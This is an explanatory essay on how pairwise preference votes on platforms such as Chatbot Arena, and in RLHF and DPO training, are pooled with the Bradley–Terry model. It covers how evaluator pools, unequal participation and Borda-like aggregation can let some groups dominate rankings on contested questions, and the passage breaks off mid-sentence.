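# Whose Values Pooled Preference Rankings Reflect

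## How separate judgements become one ranking

Companies that build AI language models need to know which of two versions gives better answers, but most everyday requests have no answer key, so companies usually rely on human judgement. An evaluator, who may be a paid rater, a survey participant or a volunteer, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. This is called a pairwise comparison. A pooling rule, which is a fixed statistical procedure, then combines thousands or millions of comparisons into an aggregate ranking of models or answers from best to worst. Developers cite these rankings as evidence of quality and train new models on the same kind of data. When evaluators want roughly the same thing from an answer, pooling mostly removes noise. But they often want different things on political and moral questions, and then the ranking depends on the evaluator pool,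 meaning the people whose comparisons were included.

The best-known public ranking of this kind began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a free website, open to anyone since April 2023. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. It later became a company called LMArena, which announced its current name, Arena, in January 2026. By the end of June 2026, Arena claimed more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users.

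### One vote

A visitor types a question, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers, labelled Model A and Model B. She can keep chatting with both until she decides, then votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after she votes, so she cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes. To keep the votes blind, Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that named a model or its maker.

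Chiang and colleagues ask for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because nobody can make so many users apply the same grading scale, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The resulting record is rather thin. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, Model A won 35.8%, Model B won 36.7%, and the two remaining buttons together took 27.5%. These figures don't show why voters preferred one answer to the other.

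Arena's official ranking excludes votes on models whose names the user can see, according to its *FAQ*. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its direct chats, where a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that votes from these battles have counted since 12 May. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena corrects for both biases when it computes the scores.

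### From votes to scores

The computation uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item one score, s, and derives the chance that item x beats item y from the difference between their scores:

P(x beats y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_x − s_y)))

Equal scores give a chance of one half. Solving the formula for the score gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds. If x beats y in 75 of 100 votes, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3, and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. (On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, that is about 191 points.) A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41 and a 90% win rate to a gap of 2.20. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction because only the gaps matter, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero and measure the others from there.

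With two models the fit is just this arithmetic, but with three or more the gaps between scores must also be consistent with one another. If x beats y 75% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, the gaps add up to about 1.50, which predicts that x will beat z in about 82% of their battles. If voters actually prefer x to z only half the time, no set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates, and the fit has to compromise. It chooses the scores that minimize the total surprise of the recorded votes, where the surprise of a vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scores gave it. For x and y alone, with 75 votes for x and 25 for y, the total is smallest at a gap of 1.10, where each vote for x adds 0.29 and each vote for y adds 1.39.

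Some pairs of models are compared more often than others, partly because the platform concentrates votes where the ranking is least certain. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide each vote's term by the probability that the platform would show that pair. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy that governs the leaderboard, claims that this keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the sampling. That is reasonable for the choice of models, but it doesn't apply to who votes, because voters come to the platform on their own and Arena doesn't sample them.

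Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. Each score comes with a confidence interval. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a "rank spread", the best and worst positions compatible with all the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

### One score for everybody

All of this assumes that each model has a single quality score, the same for every evaluator. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chance of one model beating another depends only on their difference in quality, whoever the user is, as if every vote came from one generic person. When LMArena published the code behind its rankings, the minimal example loaded three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. It had no column for the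 evaluator. The code does allow extra terms, and Arena uses them for an answer's style, its position on the screen and the company bias described above, but none of these describes the person voting. Chiang and colleagues did use the IP addresses behind votes to flag users who behaved abnormally, but this check didn't change the scoring model.

Each comparison is one term in a sum, so a person who votes 500 times contributes 500 terms. Arena encourages this, saying, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes do make the scores more reliable by shrinking their random error, but more votes from the same person make the pool more representative only of that person.

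The loss is easiest to see with a divided crowd. In one crowd of 100 evaluators, 60 always prefer x and 40 always prefer y. In another, all 100 lean slightly towards x and pick it six times in ten. Both crowds produce a 60% win rate for x and a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.41. Haghtalab and colleagues build a larger version with six models. In their first crowd, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Their second crowd has ten equal groups, each with a different order, chosen so that every pair of models splits the vote as it did in the first. Both crowds produce the Bradley–Terry ranking a, b, c, d, e, f. Everyone in the second crowd has their favourite model among the top three, but for 40% of the first crowd, the top three are the models they like least.

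Confidence intervals don't show how divided a pool is. Chiang and colleagues concede that the formula may not describe how people really vote, and they use a type of interval that remains valid in large samples even if it doesn't. But such an interval measures how precisely the data determine the best single score for this pool, so it can be very narrow even when the pool is evenly split. Haghtalab and colleagues go further and argue that when preferences differ this much, the fitted scores need not represent what people want in any meaningful way. That is a strong claim, since the scores do predict the average vote, but the objection applies when someone reads that average as a shared opinion.

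### The same comparisons in training

A leaderboard only ranks models. Developers also use pairwise comparisons to change how a model behaves, so the product reflects the evaluators' preferences.

The first tool for this is the reward model, usually a language model with its last layer modified to output a single number, the reward, for a given question and answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The standard training objective again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards in place of scores, so the penalty shrinks as the reward gap in favour of the preferred answer grows. A leaderboard ranks a few hundred models at most, whereas a reward model scores individual answers and has to generalise from the pairs people judged to answers nobody has read. The standard form has no input identifying the evaluator, so when two evaluators disagree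 about a pair, their judgements push the same reward gap in opposite directions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the evaluators. The model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and training without the penalty tends to produce strange text that scores well. The algorithm therefore maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

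Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimises the same penalised objective without a separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under that objective is found by multiplying the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescaling. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the question. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, and lowering that of the rejected one. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and still doesn't account for who made each judgement.

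An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers who train on comparisons from people with differing preferences are in effect applying a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Very few people can supply these comparisons. A table in Chiang and colleagues lists a training dataset, released by the AI company Anthropic in 2022, with 338,704 conversations from 143 people.

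Public ranking and private training also influence each other. Arena gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. Since 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the platform has also offered "AutoEvals", which rank models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Arena presents this as a way to rate a new model while human votes accumulate, which means that the rating is based on the preferences of past voters who never saw that model.

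### Which questions are contested

This matters for contested questions, though it may not matter much for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula. A question is contested when informed people disagree on it because their values differ, even where they agree on the facts. The word "informed" excludes disagreements that exist only because somebody hasn't looked something up.

That exclusion separates a contested question from a factual dispute, which evidence would settle, at least in principle. A contested question also differs from a matter of taste, because each side thinks the other's answer is wrong, and often that it would be wrong to give it to anyone. Jung and colleagues looked at maths problems where both answers were correct and voters still picked a winner. Half of the winning answers were notably concise and 48% were notably elaborate. Someone who likes short explanations does not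 think that people who like long ones are mistaken or ought to get short ones too, and each can have the kind they like.

A rough test of a disagreement between evaluators is whether it would persist if they all had the same facts and the time to check them. If it would, the next question is whether they are making conflicting claims or only reporting what they like.

Votes on sums are the easy case to pool because each sum has one right answer, though voters still disagree about them. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check the answers in 2,143 maths battles. Where one answer was right and the other wrong, people picked the right one only 74% of the time, making mistakes on things like discounts, taxes and square roots. A calculator can settle these disagreements, so the question isn't contested. Pooling also has the most to offer here. If eleven voters each had a 74% chance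 of being right, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. Real errors cluster on the hard problems, so the true gain must be smaller, but pooling clearly still helps. The crowd's votes can also be corrected against an outside standard, and in July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference.

Jung and colleagues cite the prompt "Which country is right: Israel or Palestine?" from Arena's data. Parts of any answer are factual, such as dates, casualty figures and the wording of resolutions. But the question is contested, because two people who agreed on all these facts could still weigh security, displacement and historical claims differently, and each would think the other mistaken about something important. More votes will measure more precisely how this particular pool divides, but will not bring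 the result closer to a right answer.

The votes are also harder to interpret, because the evaluator is judging a piece of writing, not voting on the conflict. She may reward an answer for taking her side, for declining to take one, or for being well organised. Across political and historical disputes, Jung and colleagues found 81 decided battles in which one answer took a position and the other laid out several views. The position-taking answer won 54% of them (confidence interval 44% to 65%). That result is equally compatible with voters who have no preference and voters who have strong preferences in opposite directions, and a pooled win rate cannot distinguish the two.

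The third case is the most common in politics. An example is whether the government should raise the top rate of income tax. How much money the increase would bring in, and how many high earners would work less or move away, are factual matters, although economists argue about them. But the answer also depends on values, such as how much inequality is tolerable and how much of her earnings a person is entitled to keep. Even if everyone accepted the same forecast of extra revenue and lost growth, some would call the increase fair and others would call it unjust, so the question counts as contested. Some answers to it are still better than others. An answer that gets the current tax rate wrong is worse for both camps, and a vote against it may have nothing to do with politics. A click on "B is better" mixes judgements about accuracy with judgements about values, and nobody can separate them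 from the vote alone.

Votes on Arena also mix mistakes with differences of opinion. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 battles after careful fact-checking. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap between those figures mostly to voters' mistakes and overlooked errors, and the students' own disagreements mostly to prompts without a true answer. Deciding which prompts have a true answer also takes judgement. When Jung and colleagues asked three people to label whether answers on political and historical disputes took a side, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

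## What it means for a group to dominate a ranking

Jung and colleagues warn that pooled votes may favour models whose answers match the views of "dominant evaluator groups". A group dominates an aggregate ranking when it has more influence on the result than the stated pooling rule would give a group with its share of the target population. The target population is the people whose views the publisher wants the ranking to represent.

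A ranking can be called skewed only relative to a target population. In the data that Chiang and colleagues collected up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. By mid-2025, according to LMArena (2025), the figure was slightly over half. Both figures are too high if the ranking should represent all the world's adults, and both may be too low if it should represent the customers of a company that sells only in the United States. Arena describes its participants as "a diverse global community" of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but this doesn't specify whom the ranking should represent. If the target were defined as whoever votes, the leaderboard would be representative no matter who voted, so calling it representative would be uninformative.

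Whether a group has too much influence also depends on the pooling rule. If one group votes three times as often as another, it has more influence than it should under a rule of one person, one vote, but not more than allowed under a rule that counts every vote once and lets people cast as many as they like. Arena openly uses the second rule. Someone could defend it by arguing that people who use chatbots all day deserve more influence because they have seen more answers and have more at stake.

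### Measuring influence

When every vote counts equally, a group's share of influence is

(members × votes per member) / all votes

Suppose the target population is half A and half B, and the publisher wants each person to count equally. The evaluator pool has 60 A-users, who cast 30 votes each, and 40 B-users, who cast 10 each. Group A therefore casts 1,800 of the 2,200 votes, or 81.8%. When they compare models X and Y, A-users prefer X 70% of the time and B-users prefer X 30% of the time. X's win rate depends on how the votes are counted:

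| Method of counting | A's share of influence | X's win rate | X's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts once | 81.8% | 62.7% | 90 |
| Every person counts once | 60% | 54% | 28 |
| Groups count by population share | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first win rate is 0.818 × 70% + 0.182 × 30%, and the others are calculated the same way with different shares. X and Y are equally popular in the population, but X leads comfortably on the leaderboard. A 95% confidence interval that treats the votes as independent runs from about 61% to 65%, well above the true 50%.

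The error in the win rate is the group's excess share of influence multiplied by the difference between the two groups' preferences. Here that is (0.818 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.3), or 12.7 percentage points. If both groups preferred X 70% of the time, the difference would be zero and X would win 70% of the time however lopsided the pool was. The more the groups disagree on a question, the more dominance can distort the win rate.

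The groups also have to disagree about which answer is better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* compared votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that the voter first appeared on the platform. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, which suggests that newcomers' higher standards had little effect on the order of the models.

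The formula is slightly too simple for Arena, which gives more weight to votes on pairs it rarely shows. But Arena chooses which pairs voters see, so no group can easily seek out the pairs that carry more weight, and a plain count of votes should be close enough.

### Where the extra influence comes from

In the example, A's share rises from 50% of the population to 60% of the pool because people decide for themselves whether to take part. Small accidents of publicity can greatly affect who does. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer project to build a training dataset for chatbots, in which English and Spanish dominated. The researchers expected the English, since the project began among English-speaking programmers, but attribute the Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community. On Arena, Chiang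 and colleagues saw votes spike when they introduced new models or updated the leaderboard. People who follow AI news closely are probably over-represented in those spikes, though the vote counts alone can't confirm it.

Unequal participation then raises A's share from 60% of the pool to 81.8% of the votes. How much of the total error this explains depends on which effect is calculated first. If self-selection comes first, it accounts for 4 points and unequal participation for 8.7. If unequal participation comes first, A-users in a balanced pool vote three times as often, which gives A 75% of the votes and X a 60% win rate, so unequal participation accounts for 10 points and self-selection for 2.7. Unequal participation matters more in either order, but there is no single correct split. A platform can count each person equally without knowing anything about them, but it can't correct for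 self-selection without knowing which group people belong to.

The choice of questions can change a ranking even when all evaluators have the same preferences. Suppose everyone prefers X to Y in 70% of programming comparisons and in 45% of all others. If 30% of the questions are about programming, X wins 52.5% overall and ranks first. If only 10% are, X wins 47.5% and Y ranks first. People who ask about programming can therefore decide the result even though everyone agrees. On Arena the voter also writes the question, so frequent voters gain influence both by casting more votes and by writing more of the questions. The formula above doesn't capture the second effect. Measuring it requires comparing the platform's mix of questions with the mix the target population would ask.

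### Other reasons a ranking can disappoint

A group can get its way without dominating. If the population in the example were 60% A and 40% B, and everyone voted once, X would still win with 54%, but A would have 60% of the influence because it had 60% of the people. B's members may object, especially if they lose on every question, but they would be objecting to majority rule, which a better sample would not change.

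Careless votes are a different problem because random clicks push win rates towards 50%, not towards any group's opinion. If a fifth of the votes are random, a true win rate of 70% appears as 66%. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes apathetic votes, cast by users with no incentive to try, from arbitrary votes, cast when answers are hard to tell apart. The paper tested the effect of random votes by replacing some of the labels in a set of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and tracking the ranks of three models.

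It also suggests finding apathetic users by checking how well each user's own ranking of the models agrees with everyone else's. This assumes that people may differ over single answers but tend to agree about models overall. That seems reasonable for code or arithmetic, but the check is riskier on contested questions. A conscientious voter from a small political minority would also disagree with everyone else, so the check could remove people the pool has too few of.

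Vote rigging differs from both because a rigger votes to push one model up, regardless of which answer they prefer. A platform that identifies such votes can delete them. In a dominated ranking, every vote may be sincere and careful, so there may be no invalid votes to delete.

Developers can also gain an advantage by privately testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena battles and 243 models and found that a few companies had done this. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some random error, so the highest of 27 scores is likely to be a lucky one, even if the variants are equally good.

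Arena disputes the size of this effect. It estimates the gain at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It objects that a claimed gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It also says any company may test as many variants as capacity allows. Both sides have a stake, since some of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers. Whoever is right, selective submission affects which models get a lucky score but doesn't change any voter group's share of influence.

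A company that trains a model on Arena's votes is training it on the preferences of Arena's pool, including those of any group that dominates the pool. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, respectively. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes.

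### How many people cast the votes

The clearest figures on concentration come from older training datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic collected comparisons from US-based workers, mostly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The datasets contain some 162,000 comparisons, so if that share held throughout, those 20 people made about 6,500 each on average.

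Anthropic chose a select list of these prolific workers, mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When its researchers later judged the same kind of comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a related Anthropic project, in which 324 workers tried to make a model misbehave. About 50 of them made around 80% of the 38,961 attempts, averaging some 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two answers, and Anthropic used such choices to train a reward model for harmlessness. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and people often disagree about what is harmful,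 so those 50 workers' values may have had a good deal of influence.

It is harder to establish who the workers were, because only 115 of the 324 answered the demographic survey. About two thirds of the respondents had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. One was Hispanic and two were 65 or older. The published results include nothing on political views. Ganguli and colleagues collected the answers anonymously and could not connect them to the workers' attempts, so no one can tell from the survey whether the 50 most active workers resembled the rest.

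OpenAssistant had a much larger pool of over 13,500 volunteers, who completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. But Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed much of the data, and warn that these users' values are probably over-represented. The project awarded points and published leaderboards, which may have encouraged the most active contributors to do even more. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers, and the project recruited them through its Discord chat server. The survey may therefore describe the most active contributors better than the average volunteer. That is partly an advantage for measuring influence, because the most active contributed most of the judgements.

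Arena's early releases allow only rough averages of votes per user. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from the research group that then ran the platform, reports 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses, or 2.8 per address. The totals for January 2024 are 240,000 votes and 90,000 users, or 2.7 votes per user. A low average doesn't rule out concentration. Even if each of those users cast at least one vote, a small group could have cast most of the remaining 150,000.

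Later releases contain much more data, but they make it hard to connect voters with questions:

- The 2023 release of 33,000 conversations has both the text and an anonymised user ID, but covers only 20 models, all of them now old.
- The log released in August 2024 has about 1.8 million battles and an identifier derived from the voter's internet address, but no prompts or answers. Researchers can count votes per address, though an office may share one address and one person may use several.
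- The 2025 release has the conversations, but the key fields that LMArena lists include a session ID and no voter ID. Someone who returns the next day can't be recognised.

About 70% of the votes in the 2025 data were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. When LMArena analysed languages and topics, it counted only the first vote from each session, to avoid giving long sessions too much weight. The leaderboard counts every vote. Including the later votes lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. LMArena attributes much of this to the models receiving the earlier conversation as context, so it isn't evidence that heavy voters have different tastes.

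The fields described for these releases don't include a voter's age, gender, country or politics. LMArena's account of the 2025 data also doesn't include the number of votes each person cast. Outsiders therefore can't use the 2025 data to calculate any group's share of influence.

Other projects have disclosed more. *3D Arena* (2025), a similar platform for computer-generated 3D objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes and a mean of 15.2. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, which the paper takes as a sign of broad engagement without a few "super voters". The published figures don't establish that, because those users, about 300 people, could have cast anything from an eighth to nearly two thirds of all votes. To rule out dominance, a platform also needs to publish the share of votes cast by its most active users.

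Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. They asked all 1,500 participants for the same number of conversations and set quotas by region so that countries with more active online workers would not dominate the sample. The profiles show that the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

### What the voters ask about

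The questions on Arena are better documented than the people who ask them. Jung and colleagues sorted the judgements in the 2025 release by topic. They used language models to describe and group the prompts, then corrected the groups by hand. Programming and software accounted for about 30% of the judgements. They conclude that software developers and AI practitioners are over-represented. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the prompts, and plenty of people who aren't developers now ask chatbots for code.

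The mix of topics matters because the models rank differently on different topics. Jung and colleagues compared the ranking within each topic with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. If more voters had been data analysts, the leaderboard would have looked quite different.

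Users asked 205 times, with small variations, how many r's are in "strawberry", because the question had become a popular way to test models. More than 1,000 other prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". The answers to a greeting barely differ, but users still named a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary noise. Some may reflect a real preference for warmer or shorter replies, in which case they would not cancel out and would raise the rankings of models that reply that way.

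Jung and colleagues identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes within the history and geopolitics category, which is 0.9% of all the judgements. The true share of contested questions must be somewhat higher, because disputes also arise under headings such as religion, ethics and public policy. Even so, greetings have nearly as much weight in the overall ranking as these disputes. Someone who uses that ranking to choose a model for political questions is relying almost entirely on votes about other topics.

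## What the pooling rule does with disagreement

A pooled ranking can fail a large group, or even the majority, after a platform has completely solved the sampling problem. This can happen even when the evaluator pool matches the target population, everyone votes equally often, and nobody clicks carelessly, so that each group's influence is proportional to its size.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their pairwise comparisons ranks red highest.

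A theorem about hidden context explains why. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but doesn't appear in the data, such as an evaluator's politics when the platform stores only her vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on votes with hidden context ranks items by Borda count, in which each person gives an item one point for every item they place below it. Red gets two points from each of its two supporters and one from each of the other three people, for a total of 7. Blue gets two points from each of three people and none from the rest, for a total of 6. Green gets 2.

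The theorem assumes that every pair comes up equally often, that there are enough votes to know each win rate exactly, and that the model can give each item any score at all. The proof starts from the best-fitting scores, where a small change to any one score no longer improves the fit. With a little calculus, this gives a condition for each item a:

sum of a's predicted win rates against the others = sum of a's actual win rates against the others

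A higher score raises an item's predicted win rate against every rival, so items with higher scores have higher predicted totals. Predicted and actual totals are equal, so ranking items by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual total, which is the Borda count divided by the number of voters.

The fit therefore gets each item's total right, but it can get individual pairs badly wrong. Solving the equations for the five voters gives these figures:

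| Comparison | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two rates add up to 140% in both columns, but the model predicts that red will usually beat blue, when it usually loses. Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

Real systems meet the theorem's assumptions only roughly. Arena weights votes in a way that should make its fit behave much as if all pairs were equally common. A reward model is further from meeting the assumptions because it has to generalise to new answers, so it can't give each one an arbitrary score.

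### Majorities, cycles and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, judge a rule by the conditions it satisfies, called axioms. In the colour example, blue is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. One popular axiom requires a rule to choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Borda and Bradley–Terry fitting sometimes violate this axiom.

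The example also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Without green on the list, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that adding green reverses this result, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Adding a new model to a leaderboard could likewise swap the positions of two older ones, even if there are no new votes comparing those two.

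Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry fitting can contradict the majority even when the majority's choices form a consistent order, as they do here (blue, red, green). They also found that it can violate a much weaker axiom, that if everyone prefers x to y, x should rank higher. Borda always satisfies this axiom, since every voter who places x above y also places x above everything below y. But when a reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank y above x, which is harder to excuse than overruling a majority because nobody preferred y to x.

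Following the majority on every pair doesn't always work, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. Borda gives all three colours the same score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that in training, random variation would probably give one colour a slightly higher reward, and the model would learn to favour it for no good reason.

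Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem is unavoidable. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant alternatives and not simply copying one person. Borda fails to ignore irrelevant alternatives. The theorem doesn't make all rules equally bad or mean that every actual electorate runs into the problem. It also doesn't rule out methods that use information about how strongly people feel, or that choose partly by chance. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) concedes that Arrow's conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, which works with continuous rewards, but still concludes that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. That conclusion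 is sound, though the example of five people and three colours is enough to establish it.

### The case for Borda

There is a case for red winning. Nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Red's average position is 1.6 and blue's is 1.8. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer could reasonably prefer one that all five can accept to one that three like best and two like least. This is the usual defence of Borda, and it has some force on contested questions, where an answer that pleases a narrow majority may infuriate everyone else.

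But Borda doesn't reliably find the compromise. In the earlier example, 60% of the crowd ranks six models in one order and 40% ranks them in the opposite order. Everyone ranks models c and d third or fourth, so they are the natural compromises, but Borda puts model a first even though 40% of people rank it last.

Borda also measures acceptability by an option's place in each ranking, which depends on the other options listed. Red beats blue only because the two people who favour red put green between red and blue. Their rankings would be the same whether they considered blue almost as good as green or detested it.

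The rule also gives people a reason to vote insincerely, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If two of blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, red would drop to 5 points and blue would win with 6. To vote this way, an evaluator must be able to recognise her favourite's main rival. That is difficult on a leaderboard that hides the models' names, but easier for a paid rater who knows which political position she wants the model to take and can see it in the answers.

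### Why the votes can't reveal a shut-out group

Haghtalab and colleagues paired this polarised crowd with a mixed crowd of ten equal groups. For every pair of models, 60% of each crowd prefers the alphabetically earlier one, so in both crowds the average Borda score is 3.0 for a, 2.8 for b and so on down to 2.0 for f. Any rule that receives only the pairwise totals, not just Borda, has to treat the two crowds identically, so it can't protect the 40% in one without also changing the result in the other.

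The difference shows up once two votes from the same person are linked. In the polarised crowd, everyone who prefers f to a also prefers f to b, so 40% of people prefer f to both. In the mixed crowd, four of the ten groups prefer f to a and a different four prefer f to b, so nobody prefers f to both. A platform could therefore tell these crowds apart with an anonymous identifier and two well-chosen comparisons per person, without asking about anyone's age, income or politics. Outsiders can't do this across visits with Arena's 2025 release, because the fields LMArena lists for it don't include a voter ID.

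It is unclear how often large groups lose out in this way on a real leaderboard. Haghtalab and colleagues ran a simulation with the 20 top models in LMArena's data. They treated the 20 largest categories of prompt as groups of users, gave each group the model ranking from its own category, and added random variation between users. When that variation was small or moderate, the Bradley–Terry top five left out a model that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred to all five. When the variation was large, the problem disappeared because no large group of like-minded users remained. The simulated groups differ in what they ask about, so the result may not hold for groups that differ in their politics.

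### Strength of feeling

A vote records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the assistant to leave the information out. The richer students gain slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

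In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, the customer base is skewed towards richer students, but a representative pool could produce the same result. Suppose 80% of the target population is high-income and each of those students loses 1 unit of usefulness by seeing the information. If each low-income student gains 10 units, showing it raises average usefulness by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 units. If each gains only 2, showing it lowers the average by 0.4. The vote is 80–20 against showing it in both cases, so no analysis of the votes could tell the two cases apart. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, no deterministic method can always correctly rank options by average usefulness from comparisons, however many it has.

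They also find that Bradley–Terry fitting does recover that order if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each one. Disagreement over minor points of style may roughly meet these conditions, but disagreement on a contested question usually doesn't, because some answers split people far more than others. For example, an answer that explains current tax rates might leave everyone mildly satisfied, while one that calls for higher rates pleases some people and angers others.

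Borda in effect replaces the strength of a voter's feeling about an option with a percentile, the share of the options that she likes less than that one. Someone who adores her first choice gives it the same number of points as someone who barely prefers it. Ignoring strength of feeling does harm in the Pell Grant case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. This gives a second argument for Borda, since people can't gain influence merely by caring more or claiming to care more.

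### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average welfare a pooling rule can lose. They define distortion as the average utility of the best option divided by the average utility of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means people could, in the worst case, have been three times as well off on average.

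In their model, each user has her own utility for each option, between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability

1/(1 + exp(−t(u_x − u_y)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one person at a time. The number t measures how reliably votes follow preferences. A little unreliability is useful because win rates then contain some information about how strongly people feel. A person who hardly cares votes almost at random, and votes become more consistent as preferences get stronger. If everyone always voted for the option they preferred, win rates would not contain this information, and Borda's distortion would have no upper limit.

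If each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no pooling rule can guarantee a distortion below

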